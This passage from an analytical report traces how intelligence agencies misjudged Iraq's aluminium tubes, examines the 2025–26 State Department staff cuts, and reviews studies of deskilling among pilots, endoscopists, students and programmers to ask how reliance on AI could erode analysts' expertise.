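The CIA's other arguments had similar problems. It considered the price, up to $17.50 a tube, too high for rockets, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for similar tubes. It took Iraq's use of front companies as a sign of a nuclear purpose, but Iraq used them even for everyday goods it could have imported legally. Iraq had also asked for an anodised coating, which a rotor did not need. The coating would protect the new tubes from corrosion, which had ruined thousands of rocket tubes that Iraq had stored outdoors.

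The number of tubes also made more sense for rockets. Energy Department analysts estimated that 10,000 to 20,000 would be enough to enrich uranium for two bombs a year, but Iraq wanted at least 60,000 and had owned 160,000 for its rocket programme in 1989. There was also no sign that Iraq was buying the tens of thousands of bearings and end caps that so many centrifuges would need. One Energy analyst was so sure the tubes would make hopeless centrifuges that he said "we should just give them the tubes" if Iraq really intended to use them that way.

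The CIA's best argument was the tubes' tolerances (how much each tube could vary from its specified size), which were stricter than a rocket needed. American rocket engineers explained that inexperienced designers tend to over-specify. In early 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, confirmed much of this in Iraq. An engineer there told them he had tightened the tolerances because his ministry had demanded better rockets without major design changes. The inspectors found the paperwork for each change, matched it with the purchase requests, and counted 13,000 finished rockets at the factory.

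The CIA had also tested whether the tubes could survive at centrifuge speeds. Its first report, in January 2003, described one tube section that had spun at 90,000 revolutions a minute for two hours. The corrected version, issued in May after the invasion, cut this to 65 minutes and disclosed 31 tests. The tubes that the CIA spun to failure broke at between 96,000 and 100,100 revolutions a minute, only 7% to 11% above the operating speed of 90,000. Energy's experts wanted a margin of about 20%. The CIA had not brought in those experts to help with the tests. Levi quotes the explanation given by the agency's centrifuge analyst: "Because we funded it. It was our testing."

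After the war, American investigators found no evidence that the tubes were for centrifuges and concluded that rockets were the best explanation. The 2005 *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush had appointed, reports that some facts did not fit this explanation neatly. Iraq had accepted lower-quality tubes for the same rockets while demanding better ones from abroad. The investigators attributed this to bureaucratic confusion and to engineers' fear of a demanding boss.

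### Why the specialists did not prevail

Energy's specialists had the better argument for almost two years before the invasion, and they had put much of it in writing by August 2001. They were trying to answer the harder question of which use of the tubes was more likely. They failed to persuade the other agencies partly because the question changed to whether Iraq could make centrifuges from the tubes. Everyone agreed that it could, with enough work, and the WMD Commission found that this agreement led many analysts at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency to treat the tubes as evidence that Iraq was doing so.

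The CIA also had experts on its side. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's authority on conventional weapons, judged that the tubes would make poor rocket bodies, which gave the CIA's analysts more confidence. But the Army analyst had compared the tubes with American rockets. He did not know that the Italian rocket Iraq was copying used the same alloy and dimensions, and he had read none of the Energy Department's papers. An outsider choosing between the two departments would have seen a rocket expert and a nuclear expert disagree, and could not easily have known that only the nuclear expert had looked at the Italian rocket.

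The CIA's presentation also wrongly gave the wall thickness of Zippe's rotors as 2.8 millimetres, which made the rotors look much more like the Iraqi tubes. The Defense Intelligence Agency repeated the figure in August 2001, as did the 2002 estimate. Energy Department analysts contacted Zippe, who confirmed that his walls were no thicker than one millimetre. Agencies that share an AI system could repeat an error in the same way, and catching it would again require someone who doubted the number and knew whom to ask.

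Secrecy made it harder to correct the CIA. Between July 2001 and July 2002, the agency produced at least nine more papers that discussed the tubes and sent most of them only to senior policymakers, so analysts elsewhere could not respond to them. In September 2002 it asked outside contractors for a technical opinion and gave them its own material and the Army's analysis. The contractors did not speak to the Energy Department and reported the next day that the tubes suited centrifuges. Their review met few of the conditions for an independent check because they lacked time and had seen only one side's evidence.

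The agencies put together the October estimate in a few weeks, at the Senate's request. At the meeting to settle the text, the agencies that intercept communications and interpret satellite images sided with the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, leaving Energy and INR in the minority. Each agency's view counted equally, even though Energy knew the most about centrifuges. The work was so hurried that INR's separate objection to a claim about uranium from Niger accidentally ended up in the section on tubes.

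Energy had also weakened its own position. Its analysts rejected the tubes as evidence that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme but accepted that conclusion on other grounds. One of these was the claim about Niger, which came from reporting that later proved to rest on forged documents. The US Department of Energy's *Iraq* (2002), a technical note dated 13 September, already combined the two views. A hurried reader could therefore conclude that Energy agreed about the threat and disputed only a detail.

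INR alone rejected the larger conclusion, writing that the evidence did not "add up to a compelling case" for a full nuclear weapons effort. Levi says its analysts contributed little new thinking about the tubes and had the good sense to defer to Energy. That is fair on the engineering, but it gives them too little credit, because they recognised which of two groups of experts had the better argument and, unlike Energy, did not accept the larger conclusion on the weaker evidence that remained without the tubes. An INR analyst also warned colleagues about problems with the Niger documents. INR was still partly wrong. It believed that Iraq was making at least a limited effort to keep and acquire nuclear-related capabilities, but postwar investigators found no revival of the weapons programme after 1991.

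The dissent reached the White House. On 8 September 2002 Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said on CNN that the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs". *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence*, an October 2004 investigation, reports that her staff had heard almost a year earlier that the government's leading nuclear experts seriously doubted this. *What Bush Was Told About Iraq* (Waas, 2006) reports that the president received a one-page summary in early October stating that Energy and INR disagreed. In February 2003 Colin Powell still made the tubes central to his argument at the UN that Iraq had a nuclear weapons programme. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that he knew of the controversy within the government and had heard the IAEA's objections directly.

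The administration's defenders reasonably replied, in comments to The New York Times, that George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, had said the tubes were for centrifuges, and that most of the intelligence agencies, including Energy's, believed Iraq had revived its programme. Tenet said he had shared the alternative views after the agencies drafted the estimate in late September. But he had learned of the dispute only in mid-September, about a year and a half after it began.

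It is less clear whether politics distorted the analysis. The WMD Commission found no evidence of political pressure on the agencies' judgments and blamed poor tradecraft. The Institute for Science and International Security (2003), a research group that had publicised the experts' doubts, reported that several government analysts felt pressure not to speak publicly and that officials tried to discredit the dissenting agencies. Both accounts could be accurate, because analysts can be free to write what they think in classified papers but unable to correct their superiors publicly.

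### The layoffs of July 2025

The State Department dismissed the 1,350 staff on 11 July 2025, the date given in the Associated Press' *State Department layoffs affect key Trump priorities like intelligence, energy and China* (2025). Secretary of State Marco Rubio presented the layoffs as a deliberate reorganisation to make the department "more efficient and more focused". The Kyiv Independent's *US State Department fires Russia and Ukraine analysts in recent layoffs*, citing The New York Times, reports that INR lost several senior analysts in a merger of two of its offices but kept several other employees who worked on Russia and Ukraine. McCarthy called the firings "shortsighted".

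Abramson, who was then a senior analyst of Russian foreign policy, gives the most detailed account of what INR lost. The department fired six of his colleagues, five of them senior analysts with an average of 15 years' experience. Three worked on different parts of Russian policy:

- INR's only analyst of relations between the United States and Russia
- an analyst who had spent nearly 20 years on Russia's dealings with the Middle East, including Iran
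- an analyst who had just become the only one responsible for Ukraine's politics, after many years on other parts of the former Soviet Union

Abramson resigned soon afterwards, bringing the total to four. If INR still had about 200 analysts, the six dismissals removed only about 3% of them, but they took away a large part of the bureau's knowledge of Russia. The Ukraine post also shows that a bureau can lack experience before anyone is fired, since the person responsible for a country at war was new to the job.

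His essay is angry, and he believes the department fired his colleagues simply to satisfy the White House. He published it through The Steady State, a group of former national security officials that campaigns against what it regards as threats to American democracy. The facts he gives about jobs and years of service are specific enough for the department to correct if they are wrong. His claim that the layoffs "severely compromised" INR's analysis is harder to assess, because nobody outside the government can compare the bureau's papers from before and after them.

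Abramson says he left partly because the administration had sidelined the department on Russia and Ukraine, and partly because he no longer trusted its leaders to protect analysts from political pressure. He does not report that anyone altered INR's conclusions. His departure is an example of an expert leaving because of lost status, without any AI involved.

In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Department of State Intelligence and Research Mission and Resources* (2026), a set of written questions to the nominee to head INR, Senator Mark Warner noted that the department had not answered the committee's requests for information about how the layoffs and reorganisation had affected the bureau. The nominee, a former INR analyst of the Chinese and Taiwanese militaries, promised thorough briefings.

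### The wider cuts

By March 2026 more than 3,800 employees had left the State Department since Donald Trump returned to office, according to *State Department cut jobs with deep expertise in Middle East*, an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. This total includes layoffs, accepted resignation offers and ordinary retirements, so it overstates the administration's cuts. The diplomats' union estimated that the layoffs fell disproportionately on senior ranks.

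The bureau that handles the Middle East lost more than 80 people, according to a dismissed employee's count based on surveys of colleagues. The department does not publish such figures but did not dispute this one. It also merged its Iran and Iraq offices. Former diplomats calculated that the department had let go 13 Arabic speakers and four Farsi speakers. Training one officer in a language can cost $200,000, so replacing those 17 could cost $3.4 million and would take years. It is hard to judge how serious the loss of four Farsi speakers was without knowing how many the department kept.

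The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that the CIA also planned to cut about 1,200 positions over several years, largely by hiring fewer people and through early retirement. The agency said the changes would bring its workforce into line with the administration's priorities and create openings for rising officers. In August Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced that her office would shrink by more than 40%. She called the office bloated and inefficient, and expected the cuts to save more than $700 million a year.

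Gabbard's office employs relatively few of the government's country experts, and many in both parties had long thought it too big. But it sets the analytic standards that American analysts follow, and its National Intelligence Council produces the joint estimates in which a small agency such as INR can record a dissent. The effect of the cuts on that work depends on which posts were eliminated. Myre (2026), in *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community*, reports that critics think the president is dismantling much of what the country built after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

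### The 2026 Iran war

The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, within eight months of the layoffs, and tested the smaller State Department. Iran responded to American strikes by attacking US allies in the region. "Nobody expected that. We were shocked," Trump told reporters. Former officials told the Associated Press that such retaliation was predictable, and that war games run by the military and private organisations had predicted it.

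If the war games had already produced the warning, a lack of experts can hardly explain the president's surprise. Chris Backemeyer, a former senior official in the Middle East bureau who resigned in 2025, said that the leadership "did not want to hear any advice from career people". He was running for Congress as a Democrat by then, but serving officials also said that their superiors ignored their advice. A White House spokesman did not really dispute that a small group was in charge, saying that Trump and senior officials made the decisions, not "no-name bureaucrat leakers". With so few people consulted, having a dozen more Iran specialists might not have made a difference.

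Staff numbers probably mattered more for getting Americans out. Former consular officials said evacuation planning should have begun long before the strikes. The public advice to leave came several days into the war, when much of the airspace had closed. The consular bureau had lost more than 150 jobs, according to an unnamed official. More than 250 laid-off diplomats were still on the payroll, and many volunteered to return to help. The department did not accept their offer and said its task force was fully staffed.

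Tommy Pigott, the department's spokesman, rejected the whole account, saying that the cuts were "not having any negative impact" on the response and that the Associated Press had relied on people with no knowledge of the operation. The department said it had issued travel warnings since January, helped nearly 50,000 Americans and arranged more than 60 flights. These figures do not show whether a larger staff would have acted sooner. The Biden administration's evacuation from Afghanistan in 2021, before these cuts, was also chaotic.

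### Whether AI was a reason

None of the officials quoted in these accounts justified a cut by saying that AI could do the work. Rubio cited efficiency and focus, and Gabbard cited waste. Abramson does not mention AI in his long list of complaints either. No staffing plan that replaces a specialist with AI has become public. The cuts are therefore best treated as a cause separate from AI, but they still leave fewer people able to check AI analysis.

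The timing still matters because the State Department lost these people while its remaining staff were using its chatbot, StateChat, and the CIA was preparing to introduce AI co-workers. Until July 2025, an AI summary that misread a Russian statement about arms for Iran might have been seen by someone who had followed Russia's relationship with Iran for nearly 20 years. The colleague who inherits the subject may be just as able, but will have less knowledge to check the summary against and probably another subject to cover.

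The nominee's answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee included plans that would help: giving analysts time for long research projects, rewarding deep knowledge in promotions, sending analysts to embassies for short periods and improving their access to other agencies' secret reports. The nominee also named China, the Western Hemisphere and commercial diplomacy as priorities for INR, but not Russia. All three are sensible subjects to study, but the British Foreign Office also had good reason to study Afghanistan when it neglected Russia.

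## Skill loss measured in airline pilots and endoscopists

The State Department lost much of its knowledge of Russia by dismissing the people who had it. Deskilling could weaken expertise even if everyone keeps their job. The best measurements of it come from airline pilots and endoscopists, the doctors who examine the bowel with a camera.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why automating most of a job can make the rest harder. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Engineers automate the tasks they can and leave people the rest. An operator then watches the machine and takes over when it fails. Those failures are the hardest moments in the job, so the operator needs more skill than before, but has had months with little chance to practise.

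An experienced operator can change a plant's output smoothly with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Someone who has only watched the controls for a long time may perform like a beginner, and will also struggle to tell whether a problem comes from the plant or from their own last adjustment.

Knowledge fades as well, because people recall most easily what they use often. Bainbridge argued that operators come to understand a process only by acting on it and seeing whether they were right. People do not retain classroom teaching without practice. In an early description of never-skilling, she reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, skills the next generation could not be expected to have.

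Watching the machine is also hard. Even a highly motivated person cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making operators keep a log helps less than managers hope, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has little basis for overruling it and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

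Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. She thought the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, since their operators would get the least practice. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, describes the same difficulty in armed forces, where soldiers must stay ready for tasks they may never perform for real.

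She based her paper's argument on earlier research into memory, attention and process control, and did not test the same operators before and after automation.

### Sixteen pilots in a simulator

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours. Each pilot spent about five hours with the researchers, most of it in a full simulator at a NASA research centre, flying into an airport that few of them knew. A second pilot beside them carried out orders but gave no advice.

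To test handling, the researchers removed the automation in stages. The pilots flew first with the autopilot, then by hand while following a flight director, a display that shows which way to steer, and finally by hand with neither. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised flying with neither, but the group did it fairly well. Approaching the airport this way, they left their assigned course once in 48 chances and missed an assigned altitude five times in 48. The autopilot flights had no course errors and one altitude error, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. With so few pilots, though, the study could have missed a modest decline.

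The pilots did worse at navigation. A flight computer normally tracks the aircraft along its route and switches to each new leg automatically. In the test, the pilots had to navigate without it, using radio beacons, a method that all 16 had learned thoroughly but no longer practised. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly and 15 reached it, so they had not forgotten how to work the equipment, but they lost track of what came next. Only one pilot finished without an error. Four failed to set the final course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing.

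Casner told Inside Science that keeping a picture of the flight in one's head was "flat-out intellectual work", and that the more worrying problems had appeared in this work.

The last test measured how well the pilots could diagnose instrument failures. Without telling them, the researchers switched off the system that announces such failures, then made one altimeter lag behind the true altitude. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 were seen to check another altimeter, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. In a harder test, the researchers made every airspeed reading in the cockpit false. All but one pilot let the aircraft slow until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off at least four times. When it first sounded, 14 correctly lowered the nose, but only five added power.

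The thinking tasks therefore suffered more than the handling of the controls. The study cannot show how much skill the pilots had lost, because nobody had given them the same tests earlier in their careers. A 1971 experiment, which Casner and colleagues took as their starting point, partly fills that gap. Researchers trained pilots to a good standard, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. Their handling held up well, but their memory for procedures had deteriorated significantly. It is less clear whether pilots lose skill at diagnosis, since many may never have been good at making sense of contradictory instrument readings.

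Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and set off more stall warnings in the airspeed test (correlation 0.76). The researchers suggest that pilots keep their skills if they follow the route in their heads while the computer flies it. That is plausible, but some pilots may simply be more distractible and would make more errors even without years of flying with automation.

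### Air France 447 and the return to hand flying

Five years before the study came out, false airspeed readings led to the crash of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked its speed sensors at 35,000 feet. AeroSafety World (2012) reports that the plane fell into the Atlantic within four and a half minutes, killing all 216 passengers and 12 crew.

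When the speed readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected and left two co-pilots flying by hand while the captain rested. The aircraft would have stayed close to level with very little help. One co-pilot pulled the nose up sharply, the aircraft climbed and lost speed, and the wings stalled, meaning they met the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. Lowering the nose early enough would have ended the stall. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. The captain returned to a cockpit full of noise and contradictory readings and did not recognise the stall either.

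Never-skilling describes the crash better than deskilling does, although writers on automation often cite it as an example of deskilling. The co-pilots had practised stalls only at low altitude, early in their training, in exercises where they knew a stall was coming. Nobody had taught them to handle an airliner manually near its ceiling, where the margin for error is much smaller, and they could not have learned it on the job because the autopilot does nearly all the flying at that altitude.

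The cockpit's design also contributed. The screen listed the fault's consequences but not its cause, and the flight director kept disappearing and reappearing with cues to raise the nose. The stall warning cut out whenever the measured speed became very low. Crews in earlier incidents had also mistaken stall warnings for false alarms. A better-practised crew might have saved the aircraft, but one accident is not enough to determine how much of the crew's confusion came from years of automation.

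Air France gave its Airbus crews an extra simulator session that summer, which included flying at high altitude with fewer automatic protections. The French investigators later asked the European regulator to require regular exercises in manual stall recovery. They also wanted training to include surprise, since pilots who know what is coming only practice a prepared response. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions allowed.

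Evidence that scheduled practice works is weaker than its popularity suggests. In the simulator study, pilots who reported practising hand flying recently were not significantly better at it. Seven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training, but they handled none of the three failures better than the others did. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar faults, which does not prepare pilots for unfamiliar ones.

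Pilots may also practise the wrong skill. A pilot who hand-flies an approach while following the flight director practises hand-flying, the skill that had lasted best, and leaves the navigation to the computer. Casner and colleagues wanted pilots to get more practice in navigation and diagnosis, some of which they could do on an ordinary computer. They also considered asking pilots to follow the automation more actively, but were unsure whether people can keep that up with a system that rarely fails.

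### The Polish colonoscopy study

The first test of experienced professionals before and after they began working with AI came from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. The AI marks possible growths on the screen.

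Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used records from four Polish centres that had introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. The centres then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction, while doctors were getting used to the AI.

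The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. Between them they carried out 1,443 examinations without AI, 795 before AI was introduced and 648 after. Their adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients, but they found them in 145. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

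The doctors did not seem to get worse at finding the most dangerous growths, though the numbers are small. They found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and cancers in eight patients, up from six.

Healthcare in Europe (2025) quotes a commentary published alongside the study that called its findings the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. They may be, but this kind of comparison can attribute to AI a change that had another cause. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the spare capacity to take more patients off their waiting lists, and the number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The patients from the waiting lists may have had fewer growths, and busier doctors may have hurried. The records did not include how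 long doctors spent looking, which affects how many growths they find.

In her review *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) considers differences between the two groups of patients a major concern, even after the adjustments. She adds that the study does not make clear whether the later patients who went without AI were chosen at random. The doctors' overall detection rate of 25.7% was also well below the American target of 35%, so the result may not apply to doctors with higher rates.

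The fall was also uneven. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, dropped by 12 points, and the two lowest dropped much less. A centre that has had an unusually good three months will tend to slip back whether or not it buys new equipment, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the result. The five women's rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Perhaps the doctors who searched most carefully had the most skill to lose, but it is hard to tell from five people.

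In the same three months, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when they used the AI, a lower rate than before they had it. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised detection from 36.7% to 44.7%. If the Polish system helped by a similar amount, the later patients probably had fewer adenomas, which would account for part of the apparent deskilling. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the doctors had become worse and the AI made up for some of the decline. They also suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated AI's benefits by comparing it with doctors whom it had already made careless. Zhou finds the claim about the trials hard to support without checking whether the unaided doctors in each one had used AI before.

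Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors had probably not forgotten what an adenoma looks like. Three months is a short time after 28 years of practice, and they still did almost half of their examinations unaided. The researchers' explanation is that people who get used to support become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was helping. A lapse of attention like this could harm a patient as much as lost knowledge, but it should be quicker to repair.

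### The follow-up studies of 2026

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues tested the effect of withdrawing AI in a Norwegian trial published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The Polish study used a different measure, so the rates below are comparable only within each row.

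| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group was significantly worse after the AI was removed. Three of the experienced doctors found less than at the start and three found more. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, and his Norwegian colleagues point out that while researchers were measuring the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days. The harm might therefore fade once doctors go back to working without AI.

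The Norwegian result is reassuring, but it does not refute the Polish one. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error still allows a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish drop. The AI also made no clear difference to their results while they had it. Some doctors found its sound signal disturbing, and the researchers suspect that the experienced ones may have been reluctant to use it. If so, they would have lost little skill by depending on it. Ordinary learning over two years could have hidden a loss among the less experienced doctors. Other research on beginners is more hopeful. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that trainees taught with AI later scored better on quality measures.

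A three-year study from Japan also found no decline in doctors' performance in examinations without AI, and the best doctors kept improving. But *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study, points out that doctors working without AI found invasive cancer more than twice as often as those working with it, although the two groups of patients were well matched. The letter suggests that the AI draws doctors' attention to tiny growths at the expense of dangerous ones, a shift that would not show in a total that counts every growth equally.

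*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Mori himself told Scientific American that more studies were needed to confirm the effect and that there was "no established solution" for it. The evidence so far makes it likely that some experienced people become less careful when they work without AI, at least during periods when they also use it, but it does not yet show a lasting loss of skill.

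### Better with AI, worse without it

Patients would not necessarily be safer if doctors gave up AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reported a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reported a Danish trial in which doctors with AI found adenomas in 59.1% of patients, compared with 46.6% for those without it, and experts clearly benefited. Both trials measured how well doctors perform with AI, but not how well the same doctors would perform if they later lost it.

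A team can perform better with an AI system even as its unaided skill declines. Suppose a team finds 74 of every 100 problems before it gets an AI system and 80 with the system, but after a few years finds only 68 unaided. If the system works 95% of the time, the team finds about 79 in 100 overall. It would do worse than it originally did only if the system were unavailable more than half the time.

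This calculation assumes that failures are random. A foreign ministry has more to fear from an AI system that keeps working but produces wrong assessments of a country just after something there has changed, when old patterns no longer hold and the stakes are high. Analysts would then need their unaided skill to notice the errors. Their drop from 74 to 68 would hardly affect the average, but it could matter a great deal in the week after such a change.

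### What carries over to foreign affairs

The pilot results suggest that a well-drilled physical skill can survive years of disuse better than the ability to keep track of a situation and work out what is wrong. Intelligence analysis is almost entirely the second kind of work. After a year of relying on translations, a Korea analyst may still read a newspaper fluently but have lost track of which general is rising and which has not appeared in public since spring. This inference rests on 16 pilots and some older experiments, but it fits Bainbridge's account of how knowledge fades.

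The form of the assistance probably matters too. An endoscopist using AI still looks at the whole bowel, with a marker added to the picture, whereas an analyst who reads an AI summary of 300 reports does not see the reports. In this way the summary is closer to the flight computer, which lets a pilot arrive without following the route. The Polish and Norwegian results may therefore understate the skill loss among analysts who work mainly from summaries. However, analysts also argue, write and answer questions all day, which should keep them more alert than someone watching an autopilot.

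Foreign affairs differs from flying and endoscopy most in its feedback. A pilot who misjudges an approach sees the mistake within seconds, and a laboratory can tell an endoscopist within days whether a growth was an adenoma. An analyst who writes that a president will probably not invade a neighbour may wait three years to find out, or never learn whether the president came close. A correct warning can even look wrong if it prevents the attack. The analyst V recognised Hamas's rehearsals for its attack. If the Israeli army had believed her and reinforced the border, Hamas might have called off the attack, and her colleagues could have concluded that she had been wrong.

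If expertise grows through use and feedback, as Bainbridge argued, analysts were at a disadvantage long before AI. Their managers will also find it harder to notice a decline, since an Iran desk has no measure comparable to the adenoma detection rate. Some of its work can be checked quickly. A native speaker can mark a translation the same day, and a forecast that a minister will resign by June can be scored by July. An agency that scored such tasks would probably notice a decline in language skills well before it could tell whether its analysts' judgment was also declining.

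It could also use the Polish centres' method and switch its AI off on randomly chosen days. Following the Norwegian trial, it could add a longer spell without AI at the end to see whether any loss reverses. If analysts recovered within a few weeks, the agency would mainly need to guard against inattention; otherwise, the problem would be much more expensive to fix.

Scheduled practice is the obvious remedy for agencies to copy, but analysts need to practise deciding which of 50 raw reports matters, noticing that two of them conflict, and working out why. Polishing their own prose without AI would be like hand flying with the flight director on. Agencies might adapt Bainbridge's hands-on period in each shift to one morning a week. This would take a tenth of an analyst's time, and managers would be tempted to cancel it in every crisis.

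An agency could use past crises as a simulator by giving analysts the reports it had received by a certain date, asking for their judgment, and then telling them what happened. Analysts would get feedback in an afternoon that normally takes years. However, these exercises would teach them about the country as it used to be, and would not let them rehearse events without precedent. The cases would also have to be small and half-forgotten, because analysts already know how famous ones like the Cuban missile crisis ended.

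## Experiments on learning and reasoning with generative AI

Researchers have measured how automation affected the skills of airline pilots and endoscopists who already had years of practice. An analyst who joins an intelligence agency in 2027 may never have worked without AI, and so risks never developing the skills in the first place, which is called never-skilling. Most experiments on never-skilling have used pupils, students and programmers, who are much easier to recruit than intelligence officers.

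Drawing on their careers in technology, universities and diplomacy, Turekian, Gabel and Martin argue in *Contextual Judgement in the Age of AI* (2026) that AI is separating junior work from the learning that used to come with it. They offer no measurements, but researchers can test the idea by having people practise with AI and then take an exam without it.

### School mathematics

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 high school pupils in Turkey. One group practised mathematics with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, which gave the answer if a pupil asked for it. Another used a version with input from teachers that gave hints instead. The control group had only textbooks and other traditional materials, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

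During practice, pupils using the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group, which had no AI, and pupils using the tutoring version scored 127% higher. After the researchers removed the AI, pupils who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than the control group, while the tutoring version largely avoided this harm.

That is a modest result for a tool that more than doubled practice scores. A manager who judges a new analyst by papers written with AI could easily overrate what the analyst has learned. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes the same problem on a larger scale in data on AI use at work, which mostly show people using skills they already have and provide little evidence about whether newcomers are acquiring any.

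The study's main weakness as a guide to foreign affairs is that it tested mathematics, where an exercise has one right answer that a pupil can copy. The chatbot also made mistakes, and PsyPost reports that pupils copied flawed answers without understanding them. A current model would make far fewer mistakes, which might reduce the harm, but pupils who copied its correct answers would still not have done the algebra themselves.

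### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied a situation closer to learning on the job. They recruited 52 people who regularly programmed in Python, most with at least seven years' coding experience. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the whole solution, while the others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

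The AI group scored an average of 50%, compared with 67% for the control group, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the AI users had less practice at it. The median AI user ran into only one error during the tasks, compared with three for the median participant without AI.

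The researchers also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How participants used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
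| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly asked it to check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

Participants who used the AI to understand the library scored about as well as the control group or better, while those who left the work to it learned much less. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference, so slowing people down is probably not enough to help them learn.

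These groups are tiny, and because participants chose their own methods, the two people who scored 86% may simply have been good programmers. The session took about an hour, the quiz came straight afterwards, and nobody's job depended on knowing Trio. Still, programmers at every level of experience scored lower on average with AI, so an analyst who switches from covering Brazil to covering Angola after ten years might have the same trouble learning with AI as a recruit.

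### Consultants and teachers

A much larger trial tested whether AI could help professionals do work outside their training. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on neglected AI risks, reports that among almost 1,000 Boston Consulting Group staff who attempted data-science tasks, those with AI did better than those without. But the AI users lost their new abilities when they lost access, as Shen and Tamkin note, and the researchers who ran the trial compared the AI to an exoskeleton. An agency that gave a generalist an AI system for Turkish politics might likewise get good papers only while the system was available. The comparison is limited, because doing a few unfamiliar tasks is very different from spending years learning a profession.

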